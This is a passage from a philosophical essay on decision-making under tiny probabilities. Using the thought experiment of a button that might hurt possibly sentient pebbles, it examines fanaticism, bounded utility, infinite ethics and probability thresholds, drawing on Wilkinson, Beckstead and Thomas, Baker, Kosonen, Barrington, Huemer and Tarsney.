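Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory but may avoid some of their consequences in practice. One reason is that we know little about how to help very small beings. Another is that improving human lives now may be the best way to improve the distant future, when many more beings of every kind could exist. He admits that the second reason avoids one surprising conclusion by relying on another. These reasons also don't help much with the button unless the chances of hurting and pleasing the pebbles exactly cancel,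 because leaving pebbles alone takes no special knowledge.

He also warns that self-interest and our poor intuition for large numbers would make some of these conclusions seem implausible even if they were correct. This warning is fair for insects but harder to apply to microbes. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong remark that even deep ecologists, who want human interests to be less central, don't ordinarily suggest exterminating humans in favour of microbes.

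### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough value can outweigh any certain modest value. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, makes this exact. Take any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value *v*. According to fanaticism, there is some finite value *V* such that

a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.

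Expected value reasoning has this implication whenever values have no upper limit, because *V* only has to be greater than *v* ÷ ε. The same reasoning makes a small chance of a large enough harm worse than a certain smaller harm. If the choice is between 900 certain injuries and a one in a trillion chance of a larger harm, the larger harm is worse in expectation when it exceeds 9 × 10¹⁴ injuries. The button's possible harm is 10¹⁵ injuries, which is above that threshold.

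The stranger in Pascal's Mugging, who promises a vast reward in exchange for a wallet, exploits the same feature. However little his victim believes him, he can promise a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) points out that if a moral theory implies that an enormous amount is at stake, even someone who thinks the theory is almost certainly false would similarly have to follow it.

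A critic who uses pebbles as the example has a weaker argument, because the number of pebbles is limited. Grinding the whole Earth into ten-gram pebbles would produce about 6 × 10²⁶ of them. Someone whose credence that pebbles can suffer was below one in 10²⁷ could crush them all with an expected harm of less than one injury. But the critic can also suppose that each pebble's pain is worse, and there is no obvious limit to how bad it could be.

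Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 choosing between two charities. One distributes bednets and would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other researches a way of running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and has a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, expected value theory favours the research. Wilkinson shares the feeling that this can't be right but doesn't trust it, because people judge small probabilities badly. He cites findings that jurors are as ready to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match is one in a hundred as when it is one in a million, and that many people treat a 1% risk of permanent harm from an operation as no risk at all.

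### The devil's trades

One can arrive at fanaticism without relying on expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years at a slightly lower probability, and so on.

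| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than one in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has given up a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night. The chance of surviving the night falls to one in a trillion, the same as the rock's, after 27,617 trades.

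Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, it is right to give up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a big enough gain, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. On a timid theory, it is sometimes acceptable to turn down any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of a good outcome. On a non-transitive theory, one gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

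The paradox also applies to suffering. One painful injury for certain seems less bad than a 0.999 chance of ten injuries, which seems less bad than a 0.998 chance of a hundred. Someone who accepts every such step, and accepts that "worse than" is transitive, has to conclude that a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast number of injuries is worse than one certain injury.

This still doesn't settle what Ana should do about the button. Recklessness implies only that some finite number of injuries is large enough, and multiplying by ten at each step gives a number with more than 27,000 zeros. A person could accept every step and still deny that 10¹⁵ is enough. Expected value reasoning also gives the specific number of injuries at which the small chance starts to outweigh the alternative.

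### What it costs to stop

Wilkinson uses a chain like the devil's, starting from one life saved for certain. To break it without giving up transitivity, a person must reject what he calls Minimal Tradeoffs, the principle that a large enough increase in value can always make up for some slight proportional loss of probability. He concedes that rejecting this principle is only counterintuitive, and perhaps less so than accepting fanaticism, so he offers other arguments.

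One of them is a dilemma for people like Ben. Suppose Ben wouldn't give up saving a life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives. Perhaps he would give up something smaller for such a chance, such as sparing a stranger a stubbed toe. If so, we can multiply the values on both sides until the smaller benefit is worth as much as the life. He now refuses the trade, even though the probabilities and proportions are the same as before. Wilkinson thinks the ranking of two options shouldn't change when all their values are multiplied by the same number.

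If Ben wouldn't give up even the stubbed toe, or anything smaller, then there must be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as we like, where no benefit at the lower probability, however large, is better than even the most trivial benefit at the higher one. Anyone who ignores chances below an exact threshold already accepts a cutoff like this. Wilkinson finds it as absurd as changing the verdict when everything is scaled up.

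His remaining arguments concern ancient history. Suppose a person judges options by the total value of everything that ever happens, and is unsure how well life went in ancient Egypt. She can't change that, but her uncertainty spreads out the totals she might end up with. If it spreads them widely enough, the risky option gives her a better chance of reaching any given total than the safe one does. It is then hard to deny that the risky option is better, even if she wouldn't have ranked it higher had she known how well life went in Egypt.

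Wilkinson also imagines that her doubts are about the Indus Valley civilisation and that years of research would remove them. She already knows that, whatever she discovered, she would judge the risky option no better. But until she does the research, she has to rank it higher.

These arguments are powerful against someone who adds up all the value in history, but less so against a walker who only asks whom she might hurt, since she has no reason to include Egypt in the sum. Wilkinson's proof also requires very great uncertainty. For a certain loss of one unit and a chance of one in a trillion, a suitable distribution has a spread of about a trillion units. The chain also relies on comparisons between tiny chances of unimaginably large benefits, which is where Wilkinson says our intuitions are least reliable.

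### Limiting how bad things can be

A cap on how bad an outcome can be would stop the chain without changing any of the probabilities. If nothing can be worse than a million painful injuries, a one-in-a-trillion chance adds at most a millionth of an injury in expected harm, which is as bad as one detour. No number of pebbles, however much they suffered, could then require the walker to do more than take one detour. A cap this low removes the rock problem, but a cap of 10¹⁵ injuries would leave the verdict on the button unchanged.

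Capping how bad an outcome can be has a serious drawback. An earthquake that injured ten million people would be no worse than one that injured a million. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially doubtful, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Monton, whom Baker quotes, makes the similar point about benefits that an added orphan's well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already considered. If the cap applies to history as a whole, past suffering may already have come close to it, and then hardly anything we do could make matters much worse.

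Baker adds a difficulty for people who aren't sure that there is a cap. He examines the rule that a person who is morally uncertain should maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reason for an option according to a given moral theory. A person who follows this rule has to include theories without a cap if she gives them any credence. Suppose Ana is 99% confident that badness is capped at a million injuries. Her remaining 1% credence in theories without a cap still gives the button an expected harm of ten injuries, which is ten million times as bad as a detour.

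### Changing the attitude to risk

Risk aversion gives people a reason to reject long shots when the tiny chance is of something good, because a risk-averse person prefers saving one life for certain to gambling on a tiny chance of saving many. When the tiny chance is of harm, risk aversion instead strengthens the case for acting on it. As Baker notes, avoiding fanaticism about bad outcomes requires a preference for risk.

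Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory shows why. It starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by an adjusted probability of getting it. Baker gives the example of someone who squares that probability. To her, a fair coin toss for 10 units is worth 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 units instead of 5. For the button, the worst outcome is 10¹⁵ injuries, and she has a 1 − 10⁻¹² chance of avoiding them all. Squaring this gives almost exactly 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹², so she counts the button as 2,000 injuries instead of 1,000.

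Taking the square root instead would give about 500 injuries, but a larger number of pebbles would bring the total back up. Only an adjustment that reduces small enough probabilities to zero solves the problem for any number of pebbles. That amounts to a probability threshold, so it has whatever problems thresholds have.

A more promising idea is to convert choiceworthiness into a utility that levels off. Baker's example is

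U(x) = 100 × tanh(x ÷ 100)

This curve is nearly straight for small values and flattens towards 100 at the top and −100 at the bottom. He tests it on a person who is 99.999% confident in a moderate moral theory and gives the rest of her credence to a fanatical one. The moderate theory scores option A at 10 and B at 5, while the fanatical one scores A at 5 and B at a million. Maximising expected choiceworthiness favours B, by about 15 to 10. The curve reduces the million to about 100, so A wins by about 10 to 5.

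With this curve, the pebbles don't justify a detour either. If each injury is one unit of choiceworthiness, 10¹⁵ injuries have a utility of −100. A one-in-a-trillion chance of that many has an expected utility of −10⁻¹⁰, which is far smaller than the inconvenience of a detour. But the curve is nearly flat from 500 injuries onwards, so someone who followed it would prefer a 50% chance of a billion injuries to a 50.001% chance of a thousand. This is what Beckstead and Thomas mean by timidity about harms, and few people would want a hospital or an army to make decisions this way.

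Baker's own objection concerns choices between serious theories. Suppose a person has 49% credence in a theory on which option A is worth 100,000 and option B is worth 0, and 51% credence in one on which A is worth 0 and B is worth 10,000. It seems she should choose A. Under the curve, however, both large numbers become 100, so she should choose B. A steeper or shallower curve would have the same problem with other numbers. He adds that she may be unsure whether to use such a curve at all, and that far more is at stake if the values are counted without it.

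### Other repairs that Baker reviews

According to knowledge-first decision theory, a person may ignore possibilities she knows to be false, even if her credence in them is above zero. She can keep her wallet because she knows the mugger has no godlike powers. If she also knows that pebbles can't suffer, she can press the button, however many pebbles there are. Baker thinks this approach fails for moral theories. Nobody knows, for example, that every absolutist theory is false, and it would be natural to read such a theory as making murder infinitely bad. The claim that pebbles can suffer seems closer to the mugger's claim than to a moral theory, since it is about what minds exist. But a panpsychist would deny that we know it to be false, and a person unsure about panpsychism can't settle the matter by saying she knows pebbles can't suffer.

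Another repair gives each moral theory influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of how much would be at stake if it were true. A theory on which stones deserve protection, held with a credence of one in a trillion, would then have minute influence even if it covered every stone in the universe. This keeps rocks from dominating, but it ignores differences in stakes that we ordinarily want to count. Baker imagines someone who gives equal credence to Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and to Dudeism, a jocular religion about taking it easy. Under this repair, bowling would have as much claim on her time as famine relief.

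*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post replying to Beckstead and Thomas, suggests giving up less. It describes the theory as a tool that fails when values are huge, so people may rationally set it aside if it leads to bad results. Ana could then multiply when the numbers are moderate and refuse when they are astronomical. This would let her press the button, but she would need some way to tell when the theory has failed. If her only evidence is that she dislikes the answer, a farmer could use the same reasoning to reject an answer he dislikes about his hens.

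Baker finds no way to fix expected choiceworthiness, and he sees this as a reason to prefer rival accounts of moral uncertainty. Under one of them, a person acts on whichever theory they think most likely. Someone who applied that rule to sentience would ignore the rock, but also an animal with a 49% chance of feeling pain.

### When no option ranks above another

Expected value reasoning can rank a finite number of options when their expected values are finite, but it may give no ranking when those values are infinite or undefined.

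*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) considers a world with infinitely many good things, each above some minimum value, and infinitely many correspondingly bad ones. Cosmological evidence suggests that the universe is probably infinite, and an infinite universe of the kind cosmologists describe would contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. A person can add or remove only a finite amount of good or bad, which doesn't change an infinite total in standard arithmetic. For a utilitarian, ending world hunger and causing a famine would then be equally good. The same problem arises even if we're unsure that the universe is like this, because any positive probability that it is makes the expected amounts of good and bad infinite whatever we do.

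The same trouble can arise when every possible outcome has a finite value, as Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, explains. The Pasadena game has the same rules as the St Petersburg game except for its payoffs, which are 2 for one toss, −2 for two, 8/3 for three, −4 for four, and so on. Multiplying each by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Adding these terms in different orders can produce any total, so the game has no expected value. Any option that might lead to such a game also has no expected value.

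Wilkinson argues that real choices may be like this. He models the distant future as isolated clusters of civilisation that multiply or die out, with some chance that life in them is mostly good and some chance that it is mostly bad. As the total value becomes more extreme in either direction, its probability doesn't fall fast enough for the expected value to exist. A person choosing between two breakfast cereals couldn't then say that either was better or that they were equally good.

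Both philosophers look for ways to fix this problem. Bostrom discusses comparing worlds place by place. A life with two units of well-being every day forever is better than a life with one unit every day, though both totals are infinite. If the walker's two routes led to worlds that differed only in one stone and her ten seconds, she could compare those and ignore the rest. But the method gives no answer for some worlds that differ in infinitely many places, and Bostrom concludes that such modifications are only partly effective.

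Wilkinson shows that a suitably curved utility function would restore the rankings, but he prefers to extend expected value theory. His method leaves out equally improbable extremes at both ends, calculates the expected value of what remains, and takes the limit as less and less is left out. A future whose good and bad totals are perfectly balanced gets a value of zero. Strangely, if the future is more likely to be good than bad, the resulting rankings place even the slightest increase in the chance that future people will exist above any finite benefit to people now. Baker notices something similar about infinite values. A more refined arithmetic of infinity lets a person avoid paralysis, but theories with infinite rewards then dominate her decisions.

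A tiny chance that rocks are sentient isn't enough to bring anyone to this point. The Earth has a finite number of rocks, and if each one's possible pain has a known, finite limit, the expected harm of crushing them all is finite too. If the universe is infinite, happy and unhappy people are enough to cause the paralysis, so giving rock sentience a credence of zero wouldn't prevent it. A critic who appeals to infinite totals is therefore objecting to adding up welfare at all.

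Even a single stone could still present the walker with an infinite expected harm if she set no limit to how much it might suffer. Suppose treading on it has half a trillionth of a chance of causing 2 units of pain, a quarter of a trillionth of causing 4, an eighth of a trillionth of causing 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds a trillionth of a unit, so the expected harm is infinite. If the same is true of the planks in the boardwalk, she can't rank the two routes. But suppose the chance starts at a quarter of a trillionth for 2 units and falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the pain doubles. The expected harm of her step is then a trillionth of a unit, and she can walk on. Nobody has any evidence about how quickly these chances fall.

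## Whether a probability threshold can be applied consistently

With almost any threshold, Ben can ignore the pebble button. But to follow his rule, he has to know which probability to compare with the threshold. An act can cause harm in several ways, and a person performs many acts, so the same risk can fall above or below the threshold depending on whether he counts these separately or together.

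### Division

Suppose Ben's threshold is one in a thousand, and he thinks there is a one-in-500 chance that some simple system is sentient, so he has to consider it. A friend then points out that the system could be sentient in ten different ways, depending on which of its circuits produces the feeling. The ten ways are mutually exclusive and equally likely, so each has a probability of one in 5,000. If Ben compares them with his threshold one at a time, he ignores all ten, and the system loses its protection even though it is just as likely to be sentient as before.

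The natural reply is that Ben should ask whether the device can suffer, not how. Kosonen (2022) states a general version of this reply in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, where two outcomes count as one if the person has no preference between them. Ten ways of feeling the same pain then count as a single outcome with a probability of one in 500.

This doesn't help when the outcomes differ slightly in value. Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile and have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray, and each commander may ignore chances below 0.003. If it went astray, Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, equally likely, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Boris may not run the test, but Doris may, because each of her two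 possible disasters has a probability of only 0.002. Both commanders have described their situations correctly, so a bad description doesn't explain the result.

A defender might lower the threshold when there are more possible outcomes, so that Doris's threshold is half of Boris's. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile has a chance of going astray just below 0.003, so he may test it. Suppose a successful test also wins him one of a thousand prizes, all of different value. Each successful outcome now has a probability of less than one in a thousand, so Morris has to lower his threshold or he will ignore success. But with a lower threshold, he must also take the possible disaster into account. Adding the prize therefore means he may no longer run the test, even though it only makes the test more attractive.

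Adding up the chances in order of severity works better. In a version that Kosonen calls Stochastic Discounting, a person starts with the mildest harm and multiplies its badness by the chance of a harm at least that bad. She then multiplies the extra badness of the next harm by the chance of a harm at least as bad as that one, and continues until the chance falls below her threshold. Doris counts her 0.004 chance of killing at least 99 people but ignores her 0.002 chance of killing at least 101, because it is below her threshold. She therefore treats her test as a 0.004 chance of 99 deaths, or 0.396 expected deaths, and Boris treats his as 0.4. The two tests now get almost the same weight, as they should.

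The method also works for the simple system if its ten possible ways of being sentient involve different amounts of pain, from 1 unit to 10. The chance of at least 1 unit is ten in 5,000, the chance of at least 2 is nine in 5,000, and so on. The chance of at least 6 is five in 5,000, which is exactly Ben's threshold, so he stops there. His expected harm is

(10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5) ÷ 5,000 = 0.009

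Ana, who counts every chance, gets 0.011. Ben gives the worst pains too little weight, but he no longer ignores the device.

### Repetition

Suppose Ben's threshold is one in ten thousand, and he has 10,000 opportunities to do something slightly convenient. Each carries an independent chance of one in 10,001 of gravely harming somebody. He ignores the risk every time, because it is just below his threshold. The chance that he harms at least one person is

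1 − (1 − 1/10,001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) describes a similar problem for absolute duties. Suppose it is always wrong to punish someone known to be innocent, whatever good would come of it. Courts are never certain of guilt or innocence, so the duty rules out all punishment if it forbids any risk of punishing the innocent, and it never applies if any doubt cancels it. A defender of the duty may therefore say that punishment is forbidden when the chance of innocence is above some threshold, and that good consequences can justify it when the chance is lower. This threshold marks where a risk becomes forbidden, while Ben's marks where a risk stops counting, but with either one, risks that each fall below the threshold can together exceed it.

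Huemer thinks such a threshold conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". According to this principle, if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. (The words "whether or not" exclude cases such as a bomb you can defuse by cutting either of two wires, but which explodes if you cut both.) Under a threshold, two acts that each carry a risk just below it are permissible separately, but doing both is impermissible because their combined risk exceeds it.

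One response is to apply the threshold to the total risk of a series of acts. Suppose the threshold is one in ten thousand, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is one in ten million. After a million convictions, the chance that they have punished at least one innocent person would be about 9.5%. A limit on the total would therefore forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Huemer adds that if each jury had to count the risks other juries had taken, the standard of proof would rise with every conviction. If it counted only its own members' past risks, experienced jurors would need stronger evidence than new ones.

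Another response limits the risk to each individual. Against this, Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war in two ways, either of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If nobody may bear more than a 10% risk, he has to destroy the city. In Kosonen's more ordinary example, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd. The bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but very likely to hit somebody.

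A defender can also refuse to add the risks together. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* discusses a case by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in which two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop them only by shooting them, which is permissible if they are attacking on purpose but not if they are innocent. For each skier, the chance of innocence is just low enough to permit shooting. Tarsney proposes that we judge each choice separately and base the verdict on the pair on those judgments, so you may shoot both. But if your only options are to shoot both with a single bullet or leave both alone, you face one choice, and its total risk is too high. You may therefore use the single bullet only if you could also have shot the skiers one at a time.

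Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive but argues that every alternative has a similar problem. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. Presumably she may do this a thousand times over her life, though she is then 99.996% likely to kill somebody. Presumably she may also take all thousand risks at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or one master button with the same effect. Now suppose that only the master button exists, and then that the risks are arranged so that exactly ten innocent people will die and she knows their names. These small steps lead from an acceptable risk to knowingly killing ten people, which an absolutist must forbid. Tarsney thinks the least implausible step to reject is the removal of the separate buttons.

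Adding up risks is less of a problem for Ben than for the absolutist. When the total exceeds his threshold, he only has to weigh it against the benefits, whereas the absolutist can't act. He can add up the risks of a million trials, find that the total exceeds his threshold, and still conclude that courts are worth having. So he should apply his threshold to the risk of a whole policy instead of a single act.

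As with seat belts, someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold still has to decide how many occasions to count together, and the combined probability of independent risks passes any threshold if he counts enough of them. He may also have to include what other people do. In another of Kosonen's cases, many defence systems each have a tiny chance of deflecting an asteroid, and together they would almost certainly succeed. If each operator ignores her own chance, the asteroid hits the Earth. If they count their chances jointly, whether an operator should act depends on how many others there are, even if she can't affect what they do.

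Huemer's own solution is to drop absolute duties and multiply the finite weight *W* of a moral reason by the chance *p* that it applies. This is Ana's rule, and it gives independent risks the same total however we group them.

### Why more footsteps don't make rocks count

The repetition problem depends on the risks being independent. For rocks they mostly aren't, because if one stone can suffer, nearly all of them probably can. The table compares two assumptions about how the risks are related for someone who treads on a different stone with every step. In both cases, each stone has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being sentient, and treading on a sentient stone always injures it.

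| Footsteps | Chance of any injury if each stone's sentience is independent | Chance of any injury if all stones are alike | Injuries if all stones are sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a trillion | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 billion |
| 1 trillion | 63% | 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion |

If a single hypothesis covers all stones, more footsteps increase the possible harm but not its probability. Ben can then ignore rocks whether he considers one step, a lifetime of walking or everything people have ever done to the ground. He could still ignore them if there were a hundred kinds of rock and each kind's sentience was independent of the others', because the total chance would be only one in ten billion.

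Treading on a stone might also fail to hurt it even if stones are sentient. Let *h* be the chance that stones can suffer, *q* the chance that a step hurts one if they can, and *n* the number of steps. Then

chance of hurting at least one stone = *h* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

The part in brackets is never more than 1, so the whole can't exceed *h*.

Under the same formula, the risk to animals can exceed the threshold. Suppose Ben's threshold is one in ten thousand, a kind of animal has a one-in-twenty chance of being sentient, and he has a one-in-a-thousand chance of treading on one during a walk. A single walk has one chance in 20,000 of hurting a sentient animal, which he would ignore. Over a thousand walks the chance is about 3%, and however far he walks it stays below 5%. If he considers his walks together, he has to take some care over the animals but none over the stones, which is the result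 most people want.

A probability threshold can lead someone to ignore a large expected harm but consider a much smaller one. Suppose Ben ignores any risk with a probability below one in a thousand. One factory scraps a million identical devices, with a one-in-two-thousand chance that all of them are sentient and otherwise none are. If scrapping a sentient device causes one injury, the expected harm is 500 injuries, but Ben ignores the risk. Another factory scraps three devices of unrelated designs, each with an independent one-in-two-thousand chance of being sentient. The chance that it hurts at least one is about 1.5 in a thousand, so Ben has to consider the risk, although the expected harm is only 0.0015 of an injury.

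### Pointless harm

If Ben gives no weight to the chance that a rock can suffer, he must think that smashing one for no benefit is no worse than leaving it alone. Few people will be troubled by that conclusion, but the same reasoning is alarming when the victim is certainly sentient.

Barrington imagines a clinician who may ignore risks below one in 500,000. Each dose of a vaccine has one chance in 100 million of being defective and killing the patient. The clinician discovers that a chemical turns the vaccine bright pink and makes it a hundred times more deadly. The risk from a pink dose is one in a million, which is still below the threshold, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the ordinary vaccine.

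In Barrington's example, killing a patient is infinitely bad. Moving the threshold to between the two risks would give the right answer until a safer blue vaccine, with a risk of one in a billion, becomes available. The threshold then has to move again, to between the risks of the ordinary and blue vaccines. The clinician used to prefer giving the ordinary vaccine to giving none, but now prefers giving none, merely because a third kind of vaccine is available.

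A better remedy is to use ignored chances as tie-breakers. Ben first compares his options without the improbable outcomes. If the options are equal, he compares their expected values with those outcomes included. This gives him a reason to leave the rock alone when he would gain nothing by smashing it, and it gives the clinician a reason to choose the ordinary vaccine.

Barrington objects to a weaker tie-breaker, which favours an option only if it is at least as good as the other in every situation and better in some. He describes two brain implants for depression. Each would cure a patient with a different set of genes, and the patient has a 0.499 probability of having each set. In the remaining 0.002 of cases, either implant would paralyse her, but only one would also cure her depression. That implant is clearly the better choice, yet it isn't at least as good in every situation, because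 the other implant would be better if she had the genes it suits. Comparing full expected values solves this case, provided that paralysis isn't infinitely bad.

But exact ties are rare. If the pink vaccine is a cent cheaper, the options are no longer tied, so the clinician should use it. Ana would agree only if she thought a patient's death was no worse than losing about $10,000. Ben and Ana still hardly differ over the rock, which either may smash for a moment's amusement.

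Some thresholds also favour a plainly worse option, even with tie-breakers. In an example from Kosonen, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and a person ignores any prize with a probability below 3%.

| Number | Ticket A | Ticket B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52–100 | $0 | $0 |

Ticket B never pays less than A, and it pays more if the number is 50. But suppose she ignores the $100 prizes by assuming she won't win one. Ticket A then has a 50 in 99 chance of paying $10, which is worth about $5.05, while B has a 49 in 98 chance, worth $5. She therefore chooses A, and since there is no tie, she never considers the $100 prizes.

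If she ignores improbable situations instead of improbable prizes, her preferences can be circular. Kosonen shows this with three other tickets and a threshold of 2%. The first pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2. The second always pays $10. The third pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise. She prefers the first to the second because the numbers 1 and 2 together reach the threshold. She prefers the second to the third because she ignores the number 1, which alone falls below it. But she also prefers the third to the first, because the numbers 1 and 2 have different results in that comparison, so she considers them separately and ignores both. Somebody could charge her a small fee for each exchange until she had the ticket she started with.

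Adding up chances in order of size, as in Doris's case, avoids choosing A over B. Tickets A and B both have a 51% chance of paying at least $10, so each is worth $5.10 by this method. The tickets therefore tie, and B has the higher full expected value.

### Why this number?

Even if Ben counts in the right way, he has to explain why he chose his threshold. Tarsney asks how it could be all right to do something with a 0.27 chance of breaking a promise but forbidden with a 0.28 chance. Making the threshold vague makes the sudden change easier to defend, but it leaves Ben without guidance when a probability falls in the vague range.

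Kosonen repeats another objection from Beckstead and Thomas, that no threshold excludes all the objectionable gambles and nothing else. If Ben's threshold is one in 10,000, no prize is large enough to make him accept a gamble with a one in 10,001 chance of winning, but at one in 9,999 he would give up any certain benefit for a large enough prize. The second gamble seems about as reckless as the first.

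Tarsney does derive a threshold for absolute duties, rather than picking one arbitrarily. Suppose a man can't remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house. Going to a game instead is worth 20 to him, and painting is worth 5. If he did promise, keeping the promise is better than any ordinary benefit and breaking it is worse than any ordinary loss. When the chance that he promised is 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Tarsney calls this stochastic dominance and thinks nobody should choose a dominated option. The threshold is 0.5 because painting no longer dominates below it. At 0.49, for example, the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20, while painting has only a 0.49 chance.

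This argument doesn't give Ben a number he can use, because it shows when caution is required but not that smaller risks can be ignored. Tarsney accepts that a judge shouldn't relax just because a defendant has only a 0.49 chance of being innocent. He also notes that if a person is uncertain enough about other things that affect the value of her options, the threshold for required caution can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

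Someone might use different thresholds for different acts. Barrington tests this on a man who has promised not to play his trumpet while his housemate is home. The chance that the housemate is home tonight is one in 365, and the man ignores chances below one in 350, so he may play. A rich friend then offers to pay him a billion dollars if the housemate is home, in return for a cent if he isn't. The man should obviously accept, so he needs a lower threshold for the bet than for playing. But suppose the friend offers him a gold trumpet, and playing it also means taking the bet. If the man ignores the chance that his housemate is home, he sees only the loss of a cent. If he counts it, the risk of breaking an absolute duty outweighs the billion dollars.

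The gold trumpet is less of a problem if breaking the promise is only finitely bad, since the man can then weigh it against the money. The bet alone is still a problem for Ben, because he can't consistently ignore a chance when it would restrict him and count it when it would make him rich. Refusing the bet is foolish if the chance is one in 365, but defenders of a threshold will say he should refuse it if the chance is one in a trillion.

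### The version that survives best

The most defensible version adds up the chances of outcomes in order of severity, applies the threshold to whole policies and uses the outcomes it ignores to break ties. It also has to measure harm as a change from what would happen otherwise. Kosonen points out that if a person ranks total outcomes instead, she may have to take a mugger's promise of a vast reward seriously because she thinks she might go to heaven anyway, which means an equally great outcome is no longer improbable. Similarly, Ben might have to count the pain of 10¹⁵ pebbles because the universe could easily contain that much suffering already. Measuring changes avoids this problem, but Kosonen notes that the method will sometimes choose a stochastically dominated option.

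It also exposes Ben to a sure loss because he violates a principle called Independence. Under this principle, if one option is better than another, then a given chance of the first should be better than the same chance of the second, as long as what happens otherwise is the same. Kosonen uses lotteries to show how someone can exploit a person who violates Independence, and the same can happen with a simple system.

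Suppose scrapping some devices is worth 1 unit to Ben but would cause 1,000 units of pain if they are sentient. The chance that they are sentient is one in two thousand, and Ben ignores chances below one in a thousand. A test tomorrow has a 1% chance of a positive result, which would raise the chance of sentience to one in twenty. A negative result would lower it to zero.

| | Ana's valuation today | Ben's valuation today |
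|---|---|---|
| Scrap the devices whatever the test shows | 0.5 | 0.9995 |
| Scrap them unless the test is positive | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Ana waits for the test. Ben ignores the chance of pain today, so he would rather scrap the devices whatever the test shows. But he knows that after a positive result he would count the pain and spare them. He is therefore willing to pay 0.005 units today for a contract that stops him from acting on that evidence by forcing him to scrap them. Whatever the test shows, paying leaves him 0.005 units worse off than if he had scrapped the devices without the contract.

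Ben can keep his money if he decides today to scrap the devices and sticks to that plan. But if the test is positive, he must then scrap them despite a one-in-twenty chance of causing pain a thousand times greater than his benefit. Kosonen rejects this solution in her own example, where sticking to the plan means accepting an even chance of losing a million dollars or winning one dollar, when the person could have declined and lost nothing. She concludes that these problems undermine every version of discounting as an account of rational choice.

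For rocks, the sure loss would be tiny. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a discovery that would raise the probability that rocks can suffer from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Ben would pay at most about a billionth of a quarry's value to commit now to keeping it open, because the commitment spares him only a one-in-a-billion chance of having to close it. He can lose much more over a simple system, because ordinary research might well raise the probability that it is sentient above his threshold.
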